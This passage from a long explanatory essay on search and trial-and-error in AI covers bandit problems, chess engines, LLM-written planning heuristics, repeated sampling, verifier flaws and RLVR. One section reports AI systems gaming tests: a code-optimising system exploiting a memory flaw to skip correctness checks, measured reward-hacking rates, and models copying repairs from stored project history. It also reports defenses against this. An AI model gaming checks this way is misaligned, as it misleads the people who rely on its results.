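| 500 | No days left | 100 |

A commuter who explores too little may stay with the worse bus for years, while one who explores too much keeps taking it after the evidence is clear. The best length for the test, about 45 days, depends on the difference between the buses, which is what the commuter is trying to discover. The house seller in the previous section avoided this difficulty because they knew the probabilities of future offers.

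Better plans adjust as the evidence comes in. For example, the commuter can estimate each bus's reliability as the highest that its record makes plausible, then take the bus with the higher estimate. A bus with few trials gets a high estimate, which falls if the bus keeps arriving late. Under the best plans of this kind, regret eventually grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of days. The commuter would then have about twice as many extra late days over a million days as over a thousand.

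### Real trials and learned models

Many actions also change the situation in which the learner makes its next choice. A driver who turns left at one junction will face different choices at the next. A model-free learner estimates how good each action is without learning where it leads. Suppose the driver estimates that turning left leaves 20 minutes to the destination. The driver turns left, takes 5 minutes to reach the next junction, and estimates 9 minutes from there, for a total of 14 minutes. A learner that moves its estimate halfway towards each new result would change the estimate from 20 minutes to 17.

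A model-based learner works out where each action leads and uses this knowledge to plan, much as a driver uses a map. If a bridge closes ten junctions ahead, a driver with a map can look for another route as soon as they learn of the closure. A model-free driver, who has no map and updates estimates one junction at a time, must make at least ten trips before the closure affects the estimate at the first junction.

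The saving depends on the accuracy of the model. If the map shows a road that does not exist, a planner looking for the quickest route may choose it because the error makes it look quick. Real trials can correct such errors, so many systems alternate between acting, improving the model and planning.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without practising in the game. They built a model of the game from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent practised inside the model. Reaching a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in fewer than 1% of its test games. It could train without trials in the real game only because people had already explored it.

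Researchers face a similar choice when they search for better programs for training AI models. *BRAPO* (2026) points out that a language model can write far more of these programs than anyone can test, because each test is a training run. If tests take little compute, researchers can try many programs and keep the best, but otherwise they have to predict which programs are worth testing. Some systems use preliminary tests that take less compute, or a learned model of the scores. The method in *BRAPO* also involves forming explicit hypotheses about why some programs perform well, testing their predictions and revising them.

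### When errors are too costly

Trial and error works only if the searcher can tolerate the errors, recover from them and notice them. The commuter can do all three, because fifty days of testing causes about ten extra late arrivals, the other bus is still available the next morning, and a late bus is obvious. A doctor comparing two treatments with the same success rates as the buses could learn in the same way, but about ten patients would miss out on a treatment that would have worked for them.

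Some errors end the search. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors, one leading to a charging point and the other to a shaft. If it knows nothing else, it has an even chance of choosing the shaft, and no balance of exploration and exploitation can improve those odds. The commuter's best plans have low regret only because the commuter can take either bus again.

Errors can also go unnoticed. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, so it may go on rejecting good customers. If a drug causes harm only after 20 years, thousands of people may take it before anyone notices.

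A simulator can limit the harm from errors and make them reversible, which is why pilots practise engine failures in one. But it reveals only the errors that its model can reproduce. If the designers did not know how ice affects a wing, a pilot could land safely in the simulator repeatedly and still crash when ice forms on a real wing.

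## How far can knowledge replace search?

Someone who knows algebra can solve 7X + 4 = 3X + 20 directly, while someone who doesn't may have to try one number after another. Newell and Simon concluded in 1976 that the amount of searching a solver does is a poor measure of its intelligence, because the right knowledge can make most of the search unnecessary. Their examples included the patterns that chess masters recognise and a checkerboard puzzle that becomes easy once the solver looks at it the right way.

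### What chess masters recognise

Chess programs in the 1970s sometimes examined a million lines of play before choosing a move. Grandmasters seldom examined more than 100. They looked almost as far ahead but considered very few moves at each point. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, gives 30⁴, or 810,000, lines. A player who considers only three moves at each point has 3⁴, or 81, lines to examine.

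This works only if the three moves include the good ones. Newell and Simon attributed much of this skill to memory. They estimated that a master needs to know about 50,000 patterns, each linked in memory to moves worth considering. For example, if the enemy king stands on the back row behind three unmoved pawns, a master will immediately look for a rook or queen move that gives checkmate there.

Such patterns help only in positions that resemble ones the master has seen. In 1973, Simon and the psychologist William Chase described experiments in which players looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it. A master remembered far more than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but no more when the pieces were on random squares.

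### The mutilated checkerboard

A checkerboard has 64 squares, so 32 dominoes can cover it exactly if each covers two neighbouring squares. Removing two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

A program could look for an answer by laying the dominoes in every possible way. It would keep getting stuck with squares it could not cover, and would have to go through a vast number of arrangements before it could be sure that none worked. The colours of the squares give the answer much faster:

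1. Neighbouring squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white one.
2. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 black squares and 31 white ones.
3. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour. If the missing corners are white, the board has 32 black squares and 30 white ones.
4. The numbers do not match, so no arrangement can cover the board.

The same argument works for a board of 1,000 squares by 1,000, where trying every arrangement would be hopeless.

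Counting colours does not settle every puzzle of this kind. Suppose someone removes the two white squares next to a black corner of a complete board, along with two black squares elsewhere. This leaves 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner because it has no neighbours left. A solver who knew only how to count colours would have to go back to trying arrangements.

Newell and Simon also cautioned that somebody has to think of counting colours, so their example may simply have moved the search from arrangements of dominoes to ways of describing the problem. They considered that kind of search largely unexplored, and would have given high marks for intelligence to a program that discovered the argument itself. Moving the search can still save a great deal of work, because a good description can be reused for every later board of the same kind.

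### Brute force wins at chess

Newell and Simon doubted that a computer would play good chess by brute force. Nothing in theory ruled it out, but experiments with large search trees had produced only modest results. In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

Even Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice of move. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level, and then considers a knight move. If Black could reply by capturing White's queen for nothing, White can reject the knight move without examining Black's other replies. Like branch and bound, this method gives the same result as trying every line to the same depth. In the best case, it lets a program look about twice as far ahead for the same amount of work.

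Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" credits Deep Blue's win over Kasparov to massive search, but Deep Blue also needed knowledge. Most lines of play it searched stopped long before the end of the game, so it had to evaluate the positions it reached, using rules its designers wrote by hand. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the chess skill of the people who wrote such rules eventually limited these programs.

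### AlphaZero's judgment

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the handwritten rules with a neural network that learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. For any position, the network predicts the result and gives each legal move a probability, higher for more promising moves. The program repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that look promising or have worked well so far. It uses the network's prediction at the end of each line to update its estimates of the moves that led there. It then plays the move it has explored most. Computer scientists call this method Monte Carlo tree search.

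AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It won 25 and drew 25 as White, and won three and drew 47 as Black. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million, 875 times as many.

Each program had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads, with one gigabyte of memory to store positions it had already examined. Critics objected that this was too little memory for such a fast search, and that the fixed time prevented Stockfish from spending longer on difficult moves. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of a tournament. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

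Counting positions overstates how much computation AlphaZero saved, because its large neural network needed far more arithmetic to evaluate each position than Stockfish's rules did. AlphaZero used four specialised chips for this, and DeepMind had used about 5,000 more to generate the training games. In those games AlphaZero chose its moves by tree search, and the network learned to predict which moves the search would favour. Much of the searching therefore took place before the match.

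Stockfish's developers have since given it a small neural network to judge positions but kept its alpha-beta search. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026, compared with 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%. Both programs combine a neural network with extensive search.

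### The exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training could replace in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a nine-by-nine board, he varied the search for each move from one position to 512. A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. This trade-off held down to a search of a single position, where the program chose moves from the network's output alone.

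Whether extra training is worth the search it saves depends on how many games the program will play. Suppose training takes an hour and the searches in each game take 15 seconds on the same computer. Training for ten hours instead would reduce the searches to one second per game. After about 2,300 games, the search time saved would exceed the extra nine hours of training.

Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, because he had expected search during play to take much less compute than training. He suggested that the main difference is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that may arise.

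Jones also found that a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the time. The odds would be the same if each player tried random strategies in proportion to its computation and the player with the best strategy won. Jones warned that this similarity might be a coincidence.

Even with training, the computation needed for perfect play grew exponentially, by a factor of about seven for each extra row and column. If that pattern continued, a 12-by-12 board would need about 340 times as much computation as a 9-by-9 one. These were small games and small networks, and the amount of search that training can replace may be different elsewhere.

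### Chess without explicit search

Chess is far too large for perfect play, but a network can play it well without a tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on positions from 10 million games that people played online. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in each position for a twentieth of a second, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and played the legal move with the highest prediction.

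The network could not have relied on memory alone, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, nearly as many as AlphaZero did with search. But in a tournament between programs, those that searched did better:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | – |
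| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 (1.5 seconds per position) | – | 2935 |

Without search, AlphaZero and Leela relied only on their networks' predictions of the game's result. Adding a modest search raised their ratings by more than 400 points. Search also helps language models that play board games. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports significant gains from two methods, one in which a separate program runs the search and one in which the model writes out the search tree itself.

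Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which they described as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs online was only 2299. They suggested that the two groups' ratings might not be comparable, and that programs might be better than people at exploiting its occasional tactical mistakes. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks, noting that online ratings run well above those from face-to-face play and that nobody has tested these networks in long games.

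The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. If several moves all had a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, it could switch between plans without carrying any of them out, and might eventually draw or lose. Human opponents often resign in such positions, but programs play on. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a rule: if the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the network played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The network also received only the current position, with no record of earlier ones, so another rule helped it avoid draws by repetition.

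### Do chess networks search internally?

A network that plays without a separate search might still look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network processes a position in 15 layers, with a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, because these seemed most likely to require looking ahead.

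They found three signs that the network's choice of move depended on the follow-up, meaning the move it would make after the opponent's reply:

- They replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly different position. When this was the square where the follow-up would land, the network's preference for the correct move fell, on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had much less effect.
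- One connection in the network often carried information from that square back to the square of the current move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking it had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18%.
- A simple program that read the network's internal numbers could predict the follow-up with 92% accuracy.

Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Trial and error also requires considering alternatives, not just following one good line. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that the network does this. Altering the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to another. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the player's fourth, but they were faint and depended heavily on the type of position. A tree search can continue for as long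 as time allows, while this network does the same 15 layers of computation however hard the position is.

The network may also find the right move internally and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, determined which move the network would have chosen after each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which it had the right move at an earlier layer but not at the end. Most of these solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually switched to a quieter move. Its later layers favoured safer moves, which is sensible in most positions. When the researchers adjusted the network to counteract this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

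A very short search could have caught most of these mistakes by trying both the correct move and the network's chosen move and comparing the results. In 97% of the puzzles, the network predicted a better result from the position after the correct move than from the one after its chosen move.

Further training can also recover some missed moves. Miłosz and colleagues had one of Leela's networks play against itself without tree search, which raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. In 71% of the puzzles it had originally failed, the correct move had been its second choice. But the training did not help with puzzles in which the network had given the correct move a probability below about 5%. A copy trained only on puzzles improved more at puzzles but became about 260 rating points weaker in games.

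### Language models write the heuristics

Experts have traditionally designed the estimates that guide planning programs, but language models can now write them. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked a model for 25 short programs for each type of problem, each estimating how many actions remained. They tested all 25 on practice problems, kept the best and used it on new problems, many of them much larger. In block stacking, for example, the largest practice problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem 488.

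The planner always continued from the situation with the lowest estimate. It solved 373 of 720 test problems with estimates from the language model DeepSeek R1, and 243 with FF, a widely used estimate designed by experts. Even a much faster planner solved only 324 with the best of six expert-designed estimates. The language model's mistakes could slow down the search but could not produce an invalid plan, because the planner considered only permitted actions. On problems about robots painting floor tiles, the planner solved only four of 90 with the model's estimates, compared with ten with FF.

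Each of these estimates applied to one type of problem. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models write programs that compute estimates for any type. An evolutionary algorithm selected the best programs for the models to rewrite. On eight types of problem not used in this process, the best program solved more problems than any expert-designed estimate they tested.

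A planner calculates its estimate for every situation it reaches, so an accurate estimate can still be a poor choice if it takes too long to calculate. Gestrin and Seipp therefore kept a range of programs for calculating the estimate, from fast and rough to slow and accurate. Starting from an estimate that gave no guidance worked better than starting from the FF heuristic, apparently because it led to more varied programs.

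None of these estimates guarantees the shortest plan. That requires an admissible heuristic, which is never too high. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, had a language model write estimates together with proofs that they were admissible, and a program called Lean checked the proofs. For problems in which a lift carries passengers between floors, the estimate was

2W + R + F

Here W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number in the lift, and F is the number of other floors that the lift must visit to collect or deliver them. Each waiting passenger needs two actions, getting in and getting out, and each passenger in the lift needs one. Each journey between floors reaches at most one of the F floors, so the total never exceeds the number of actions required.

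The formula's estimate can be too low. Suppose the lift is on floor 1, Ann is waiting on floor 2 to go to floor 3, and Bob is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 2. The formula gives 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. But the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice, so the shortest plan takes seven actions, and A* still has to search for it.

With a limit of five minutes per problem, a planner using these estimates solved 348 of 1,170 problems optimally, or about 30%. Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 272. The biggest difference was in problems about collecting spanners, where the model's estimate showed when too few spanners remained within reach. Scorpion did better on five of the 13 types of problem.

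### When the problem is unfamiliar

The lift formula saves search on every new lift problem but is useless for stacking blocks. The language model in *LeanPlan* had to develop a new estimate for each type of problem, which took about ten versions and 70 minutes on average and cost about $17. This knowledge could also fail on a familiar type of problem. The planner rejected three of the 1,170 test problems because they broke an assumption that had held in all the practice problems.

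Newell and Simon had expected this. They wrote that a solver that knows enough goes straight towards its goal, but may again face a large amount of search once its knowledge runs out. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested how much language models depend on familiar descriptions. They gave models 360 planning problems to solve without a planner, then replaced the name of every object and action with random letters, which left the structure unchanged.

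| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance fell the least, but it wrote much longer chains of reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. It needed more computation to make up for clues that the names had provided, though longer reasoning is not always search. Gemini still often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure, so the problems were not completely unfamiliar. The conventional planner solved the same 234 problems with either set of names because it never used their meanings and had to search in both cases.

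## What do language models gain from repeated attempts?

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Even a model that is rarely right will usually produce a correct answer if asked enough times, but this helps only if somebody can tell which answer is correct.

### Coverage

Suppose each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is correct is therefore

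1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.01, 100 attempts succeed 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts.

Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. To estimate it, researchers usually have the model make more than k attempts at each problem, then calculate how often a random selection of k would include a correct one. For example, if two of ten attempts at a problem are correct, 56 of the 120 possible selections of three contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%.

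*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad study of how coverage grows with repeated attempts, using up to 10,000 per problem. Its title refers to the typing monkeys that also gave the British Museum algorithm its name. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in published software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per bug. With 250 attempts per bug, its coverage rose to 56%. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt per bug.

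Repetition could also save money. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the faults. One attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

Repetition does not help if the model never produces a solution. Brown and colleagues tested eight models from the Pythia family on programming competition problems. None solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

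### Why averages improve more slowly

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using it with an average value of p gives the wrong answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes a small model that solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

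The table compares two imaginary sets of problems, each with an average p of 0.5. In one set p is 0.5 for every problem, and in the other it is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if all are equally hard | Unsolved if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Almost none | 1% |

In the second set, the first few attempts solve most of the easy problems, and most later attempts are on the hard ones. The unsolved share after k attempts follows a power law, 1/(k + 1), so each halving takes about twice as many attempts. With a larger proportion of very hard problems, halving the unsolved share might take four or ten times as many attempts.

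In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that in Brown and colleagues' data, the chance of failure on each mathematics problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over all the problems followed a power law. They proved that such a power law requires the problems' single-attempt success rates to be distributed in a particular way near zero.

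Better training can make extra attempts more useful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a power law on programming tasks too, steeper for models trained with more computation.

### Someone has to pick the right answer

A user who wants one answer benefits from repeated attempts only if the system can identify a correct attempt. Brown and colleagues found that increasing the attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of mathematics problems that one model solved at least once from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when they selected answers by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

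*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains why voting stops becoming more accurate as attempts are added. With enough attempts, the vote almost always picks the model's most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. A single attempt is right 30% of the time, but a vote among thousands is almost certain to be wrong. If no wrong answer appeared more than 10% of the time, the same vote would almost certainly be right.

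The accuracy of voting therefore cannot rise, in the long run, above the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling. They measured it with 256 attempts by a very small model at each of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. Voting was still much better than a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but voting often succeeded without such a majority because the wrong answers were scattered.

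A trained judge can do better than a vote, but it also has trouble picking out correct answers that are rare. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) gave a model 441 hard geometry problems and used a second model to estimate the probability that each attempt was correct. They then chose answers by a vote that gave more weight to attempts with higher estimates. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 37.87% to 37.99%.

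This method chose the correct answer 5% of the time when it appeared just once among the 16 attempts, and 76% of the time when it appeared at least three times. Taking the attempt with the highest estimate found only 15% of the correct answers that appeared once. Extra attempts can therefore raise coverage by adding correct answers that the selection method is unlikely to choose.

The same gap appears outside mathematics. In *ScaleDiag*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had models locate buttons and other items on a computer screen. Using the right location to choose the best of eight attempts would have raised accuracy by 5.1 to 11.0 percentage points, but choosing the most central of the eight locations gave almost no improvement.

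Coverage can also include lucky guesses. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts. In the geometry study, another model, which was not told the correct answers, checked 195 of the derivations that ended in the correct number and judged only 12 to be supported by the given facts. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. The checking model may have been too strict in some cases, since about 12% of its rejections involved details that the written description of the diagram left unclear. Even so, coverage of 68.93% probably overstates how many of these problems the tested model could solve by valid reasoning.

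### When the test accepts wrong answers

An automatic test avoids the need for a vote, but many tests accept some wrong answers. Suppose a model is right once in 1,000 attempts, and the test accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. In 100,000 attempts, the model will give about 100 right answers and 99,900 wrong ones. The test will accept all the right answers and about 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right. A million attempts would give ten times as many of each and leave the percentage unchanged.

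Iyengar derives a formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer when the user picks at random from those accepted:

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

Here s is the chance that the test accepts an attempt, and a is the chance that an attempt is both accepted and right. The second part of the formula is the chance that the test accepts at least one of k attempts. This chance approaches 1 as k grows, so the result approaches a/s but never exceeds it. In the example, a is 0.001 and s is 0.01099.

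| Attempts | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 9% |

A test that accepts one wrong answer in 100 will probably accept nothing in the first few attempts, so its flaw hardly matters at that stage. After about 1,000 attempts, only a better test or a better model would help. If the test accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000, about 91% of accepted answers would be right. If the model were right ten times as often, with the original test, 50% of accepted answers would be right.

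Rejecting right answers is a less serious fault than accepting wrong ones. If a test never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the right ones at random, the searcher needs about twice as many attempts but can still trust the result. Proof checkers such as Lean reliably reject wrong proofs, which helps explain why large-scale search suits mathematics so well.

Adding judges may not fix a flawed test, because judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

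Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how flawed tests affect results on programming tasks. They ran much more thorough tests on programs that had passed the short tests in a standard set of tasks. Those by weaker models were more likely to fail the thorough tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

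An accepted wrong answer can also do more harm than no answer, for example if a company installs a faulty program. When Stroebl and colleagues included a penalty for such mistakes, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. A model tends to need many attempts on hard problems, where an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong. If the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use a weak model at all.

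### Solutions that pass without doing the task

The 1% in the example applies when the test's mistakes are accidental, but a search with enough attempts may find a weakness in the test and use it repeatedly. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced a system that used a language model and an evolutionary algorithm to write faster programs for graphics chips. Outside analysts could not reproduce the claimed speeds. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory, which in a number of cases let programs avoid the correctness check.

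The coverage formula applies to such tricks as well as to solutions. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a search through 10,000 candidates has a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. An evolutionary algorithm will then make many copies of it because its score is excellent. This is the same problem as with the cleaning robot that covers its dust sensor, and a longer search makes it more likely.

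How often models game a test depends on the model and the task. The evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one task from another set. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that the rates may differ because the model could see the whole scoring program in the second set. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rate ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Even a low rate matters in a large search, because at 0.7% per run, 100 independent runs have about a 50% chance of including at least one case.

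Sometimes a model produces a correct solution without doing the task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes leading models that were supposed to repair software but instead searched the project's stored history for the later change that might contain the repair. Testing the finished program more thoroughly would not catch this, because a copied repair works as well as an original one. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes more generally that these tests check only the final state of the software, not how the model produced it.

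Developers can make cheating harder in several ways. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one team deleted the later history before training and ran each repair in a separate environment so that the model could not tamper with the test. A second model then examined the repairs that passed, and any it judged to be cheating earned no reward. The second model can also make mistakes, so a long enough search might find a cheat that it misses.

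### Revising instead of starting again

When a model makes independent attempts at a problem, it cannot use one attempt to improve the next. It can instead work through the problem in one long chain of reasoning, notice a mistake, go back to the step before it and try something else, which programmers call backtracking.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time. An independent attempt succeeds only if all ten are right, which happens on average once in 1,024 attempts. If every attempt runs to the end, the search takes 10,240 steps on average. A model that could backtrack, recognising each mistake immediately and trying that step again, would take about 20. The advantage of backtracking is smaller when the model is more reliable. If each step is right 90% of the time, independent attempts take about 29 steps on average and backtracking takes about 11.

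These figures assume that the model always detects its mistakes, but its judgement is another imperfect test. If it misreads the question and doesn't detect the error, every later step may build on it, whereas a fresh attempt might read the question correctly. Independent attempts can also run at the same time on different computers, while each step in a chain has to wait for the one before.

Models can recover from some mistakes. In the earlier experiment with false remarks, the small model usually recovered if it could continue. But it had already found the right answer before each remark, so recovering was probably easier than solving the problem for the first time.

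Feedback from outside the model can make revision more reliable. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write programs for graphics chips over several rounds, each building on the last, and found that rewarding a slow program could be worthwhile if it led to a faster one later. Judging each version only by its own speed might discard a useful intermediate step, as scoring robots by their distance from the goal did in the deceptive maze.

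For a given amount of computation, a user can generate one chain of reasoning of 10,000 words or ten chains of 1,000. Bay and Yearick argue that the choice depends on how the final answer is selected. More attempts remain useful when a reliable test can check the answers, but when the answers are put to a vote, the result stops changing within a few dozen attempts. A user can also combine the two methods by running several chains that each involve backtracking.

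### Learning from the attempts that pass

Neither repeating nor revising changes the model itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, uses trial and error to change the model. A common version repeats three steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a problem, for example eight.
2. A program tests each answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The training process adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

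If two of the eight answers pass, the average reward is 0.25. The two passing answers have rewards above that average, so the model becomes more likely to write answers like them. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the group provides no direct information about what to change. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers fail in 92% of groups. Thorndike's cats had the same limitation, since they could learn to press a lever only if they happened to press it.

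Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can greatly improve a model's first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it also lets a model solve new problems or just makes it more likely to produce solutions it could already find through repeated attempts.

### Does this training narrow what a model can solve?

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that training of this kind often raised accuracy on one attempt but lowered coverage when models had many attempts. With enough attempts, the original model solved more of the problems than the trained one. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" and tested an explanation for it. He trained a model with 7 billion parameters on difficult competition mathematics and measured its coverage of other problems from the same collection:

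| Attempts per problem | Before training | After RLVR | After RLVR with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) more than doubled accuracy on one attempt, and the trained model was still ahead of the original at 64 attempts. At 256 attempts, it was 0.8 percentage points behind, but results varied by about that much between three repetitions of the training, so this is weak evidence of a loss. On an easier set of problems, the share solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 96.2% to 97.2%.

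Zhou argues that training can make a model lose correct answers that were already rare. While group after group of attempts at a hard problem fails, training still adjusts the model to do better on other problems. Those adjustments also change how the model answers the hard problem, and may make correct answers even rarer before any earns a reward.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. Zhou first checked whether the original model could solve each problem at least once in eight attempts. If it could not, he left the problem out of the usual training and added a penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour on it. Coverage at 256 attempts then rose to 73.0%, and accuracy on one attempt also improved. Any loss from ordinary RLVR seems to depend on how developers train the model, and they may be able to avoid it.

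Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that the choice of training problems also affects coverage. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured its coverage at 128 attempts on three test sets. Training on problems of every difficulty lowered coverage on all three, by 0.9 to 5.1 points. Training only on problems that were hard for the model raised coverage by 1.1 and 0.2 points on two sets and lowered it by 0.9 points on the third.

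These totals understate how much the model changed. As it practised on hard problems, it became able to solve a steadily growing share of the problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. But after long training it also began to fail problems that it used to solve, and its total coverage fell. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this forgetting explains some of the conflicting results. They cite two papers, *ProRL* and *RL Grokking Recipe*, in which training enabled models to solve more unfamiliar or extremely hard tasks. A model that initially solves almost none of the test problems has few solutions to lose, so its gains show up in the total.

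A model may fail a problem 128 times before training and solve it afterward without having gained a new ability. If the original model had a 0.5% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 128 attempts more than half the time, but it would almost certainly succeed given thousands of attempts. In principle, a model that gives every possible answer a nonzero probability would solve every problem with unlimited attempts, so training could not extend the set of problems it can solve. But if training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, the model can solve a problem that was previously out of reach in practice.

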